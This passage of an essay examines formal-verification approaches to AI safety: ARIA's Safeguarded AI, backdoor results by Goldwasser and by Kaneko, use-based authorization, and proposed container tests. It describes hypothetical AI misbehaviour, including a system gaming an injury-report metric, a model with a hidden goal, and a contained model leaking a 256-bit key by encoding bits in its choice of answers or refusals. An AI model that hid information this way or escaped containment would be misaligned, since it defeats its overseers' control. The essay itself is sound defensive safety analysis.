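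Ammann would also add a monitor that compares the world with the model while the system is running. In the storm, it would detect that the inflow had passed 5 units an hour and open the outlet. Hatfield-Dodds, in another comment on her post, calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The monitor is useful because it tests the model on which the guarantee depends. But people who hear "guaranteed safe" may not realize that the guarantee is conditional.

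### Agreeing on what "safe" means

"The chatbot never gives harmful advice" is hard to write as a formula, unlike "the tank never overflows", because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about their lives. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

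A developer could choose a substitute that is easier to measure, such as the number of users who report an injury. A capable system might then reduce reports by discouraging users from making them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proof would make the problem worse in one respect, because it would certify that the system met the target.

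Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal target, so theirs is not at a disadvantage. Training does need one, but a developer who trains a model on a rough measure of helpfulness doesn't usually claim to have proved that the model is helpful.

Ammann responds by limiting the approach to settings that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She considers natural language too open for formal specifications and doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, and about the dangers of general AI when asked why it matters. He acknowledges that these are often different advocates. The complaint is still fair, since many of the systems that people most want certified use natural language.

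### Finding the certificate

Labor used to be the main obstacle to finding proofs about software. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. AI has greatly reduced the labor needed, as con-leche and the Riemann proof show.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but thought the real difficulty was modeling and specification. Advocates now agree that this is the difficult part. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and audit.

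For some claims about a network's weights, proofs that take little computation may not be enough. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that lets anyone with its key change a network's answer by altering the input slightly. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can give one simple type of classifier a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with the full weights and training data. Their proof depends on the Continuous Learning With Errors problem being as hard as cryptographers assume.

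This result limits certificates as well as detectors. If people could efficiently compute a certificate for every clean classifier of this type from its weights and data, they could detect backdoors by trying to compute one. A certificate would therefore need information beyond the weights and data. Because the dishonest trainer runs the normal training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply those numbers and require proof that the trainer ran the algorithm correctly. This works only if the customer knows which algorithm to ask for.

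A backdoor may be easier to recover if the attacker can influence the model only through the labels on its training examples, a case Kaneko (2026) considers in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If the model can learn from those labels which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn this too by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to recover. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which an auditor who only suspects a backdoor doesn't have.

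### Checking the proof and the machine

Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code. This helps less with claims about what happens inside a large network, because the only known proofs of this kind are for networks that are tiny by current standards.

Dickson raises a different problem, that of knowing whether a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. A DNA synthesizer could have a manufacturing defect or a secret modification. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need intensive, continuous physical inspections. Ammann's 2026 thesis treats this as an open problem and mentions zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware as possible solutions.

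### ARIA's change of plan

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a program at ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

Dalrymple, who then directed the program, dropped part of that plan in late 2025. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the latest AI models had all been more capable than he expected, so he no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop specialized ones. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for modeling and proof. Ammann, who has since become director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

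The first applications of ARIA's £59 million program, which ends in 2027, are now in cybersecurity. According to *Safeguarded AI*, eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA presents the move to cybersecurity as a response to faster progress in AI. The move also shifts the program toward claims that people can state formally and that skeptics are more likely to accept.

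### Authorizing uses instead

Konrad and colleagues argue that permission should depend on the particular use rather than on a certificate for the model, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In an experiment they cite, consultants with AI did better than those without it on many tasks, but were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution on one complex task.

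For each use, Konrad and colleagues would record whether six safeguards are in place, including monitoring, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. If any safeguard is missing, the use does not go ahead, however good the others are. The scheme allows for formal proofs, but Konrad and colleagues consider a proof decisive only within its own formal system.

This is a better basis than a certificate for most decisions about AI in hospitals or banks, where mistakes come to light and people can correct them. In practice, even the basic safeguards are often missing. One review they cite found that only 9.0% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the US included a plan to study the device after its release. The scheme is weakest for rare, catastrophic and irreversible failures, where a proof covering every case would be most valuable, because monitoring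 would find them too late.

### Three claims

The table applies the four conditions to three claims, from easy to hard.

| Claim | Can someone state it formally? | Do skeptics accept the statement? | Can someone find a certificate? | Is checking feasible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This small network is right on at least 95% of inputs | Yes | Yes, but it says little about alignment | Yes | Yes, but only for tiny networks |
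| The software around the model never sends data outside | Yes, for listed channels | Only if the list is complete | Probably | Yes |
| This model has no hidden goal | No | There is nothing yet to accept | Unknown | Not with current methods |

Compact proofs already provide certificates for the first claim, but they do not rule out rare failures. Even a bound of 100% would be evidence of safety only if the specification defined the right answers well.

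The claim about data is more promising because its proof can ignore the network's internals. The proof assumes the model may output anything, so a larger model doesn't make it harder. One way to state the claim is to compare two runs of the software with the same user requests but different secret files. If everything the software sends out is identical in both runs, whatever the files contain, it has leaked nothing through the channels being compared. The comparison can still omit a channel, as the developers of seL4 found when researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre.

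The strict version also prevents the model from answering any question about the files. If the software lets approved answers through, the model can hide information in its choice of answer. If each question has 1,024 acceptable answers, each choice can carry 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so the model can leak a 256-bit encryption key in 26 answers. Ammann's remedy is to accept an answer only if it comes with a proof that no other answer is correct. The model can then signal at most one bit per question, by answering or declining. Leaking the key would take 256 questions and, with the simplest code, about 128 refusals, which someone would probably notice. But few questions that people ask a language model have only one correct answer.

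The third claim, "has no hidden goal", is hard even to state formally. A developer could replace it with a formal property such as "never issues a command on this list, whatever the input", but a model with a hidden goal might pursue it through commands that are not on the list. Alternatively, researchers could try to define a goal as a pattern in the weights. They would then have to convince skeptics that every dangerous goal produces such a pattern, and find a proof, short enough to check, that the pattern is absent. The result by Goldwasser and colleagues rules out any method that would work on every network a dishonest developer could produce, but it doesn't rule out a method for goals that arise in ordinary training.

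### Which demonstration would change minds

The HACMS program convinced people that verified software was worth having because professional attackers failed to break into it. In 2025, Dalrymple proposed a formally verified firewall as a similar demonstration. It would protect connections over the public internet, such as those that control power grids and water systems. A successful firewall would show how much AI has lowered the cost of verified software, but it would not be evidence about the behavior of any AI system.

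ARIA's work on containing AI agents comes closer to alignment. A container could be tested much as the HACMS helicopter was, with the attackers starting in control of one compartment. A strong model would start inside the container with a secret file and instructions to get the file out, while human attackers would have the full source code. The developers would publish the theorem and its assumptions beforehand.

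If the container held, a skeptic should concede that, whatever the model's goals, the file cannot leave through the listed channels unless one of the published assumptions is false. The skeptic would also have to stop calling the whole approach "vaporware", as Hatfield-Dodds does. Hatfield-Dodds says he would love to see a demonstration and perhaps lose a bet. But the skeptic could still doubt that the model is honest in the answers it is allowed to give, or that it would behave well without the container.

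A failure would also be informative. If the file got out through a listed channel, either the proof checker would be faulty or the running system would not match its description. If it got out some other way, the list would be incomplete, and engineers would know which channel to add.

A demonstration about the model itself could start with a small part of it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests translating some of what a network has learned into verified code. It notes that a physicist can write down how to steer a rocket but not how they recognize their own mother. If a developer replaced the part of a system that approves payments with such code, skeptics could check how the code handles every payment, but they would learn nothing about the parts that nobody could translate.

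None of these demonstrations would test for a hidden goal. Such a test would require a definition of a hidden goal that developers and skeptics both accept before they see the result. fvncc, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks formal certificates of alignment in the real world are largely out of reach and proposes a table that lists the assumptions behind each approach to alignment. One such assumption is that a model trained only to predict data does not behave strategically. As fvncc says, this assumption is almost certainly unjustified, but researchers could make progress by replacing it with a better-supported one.
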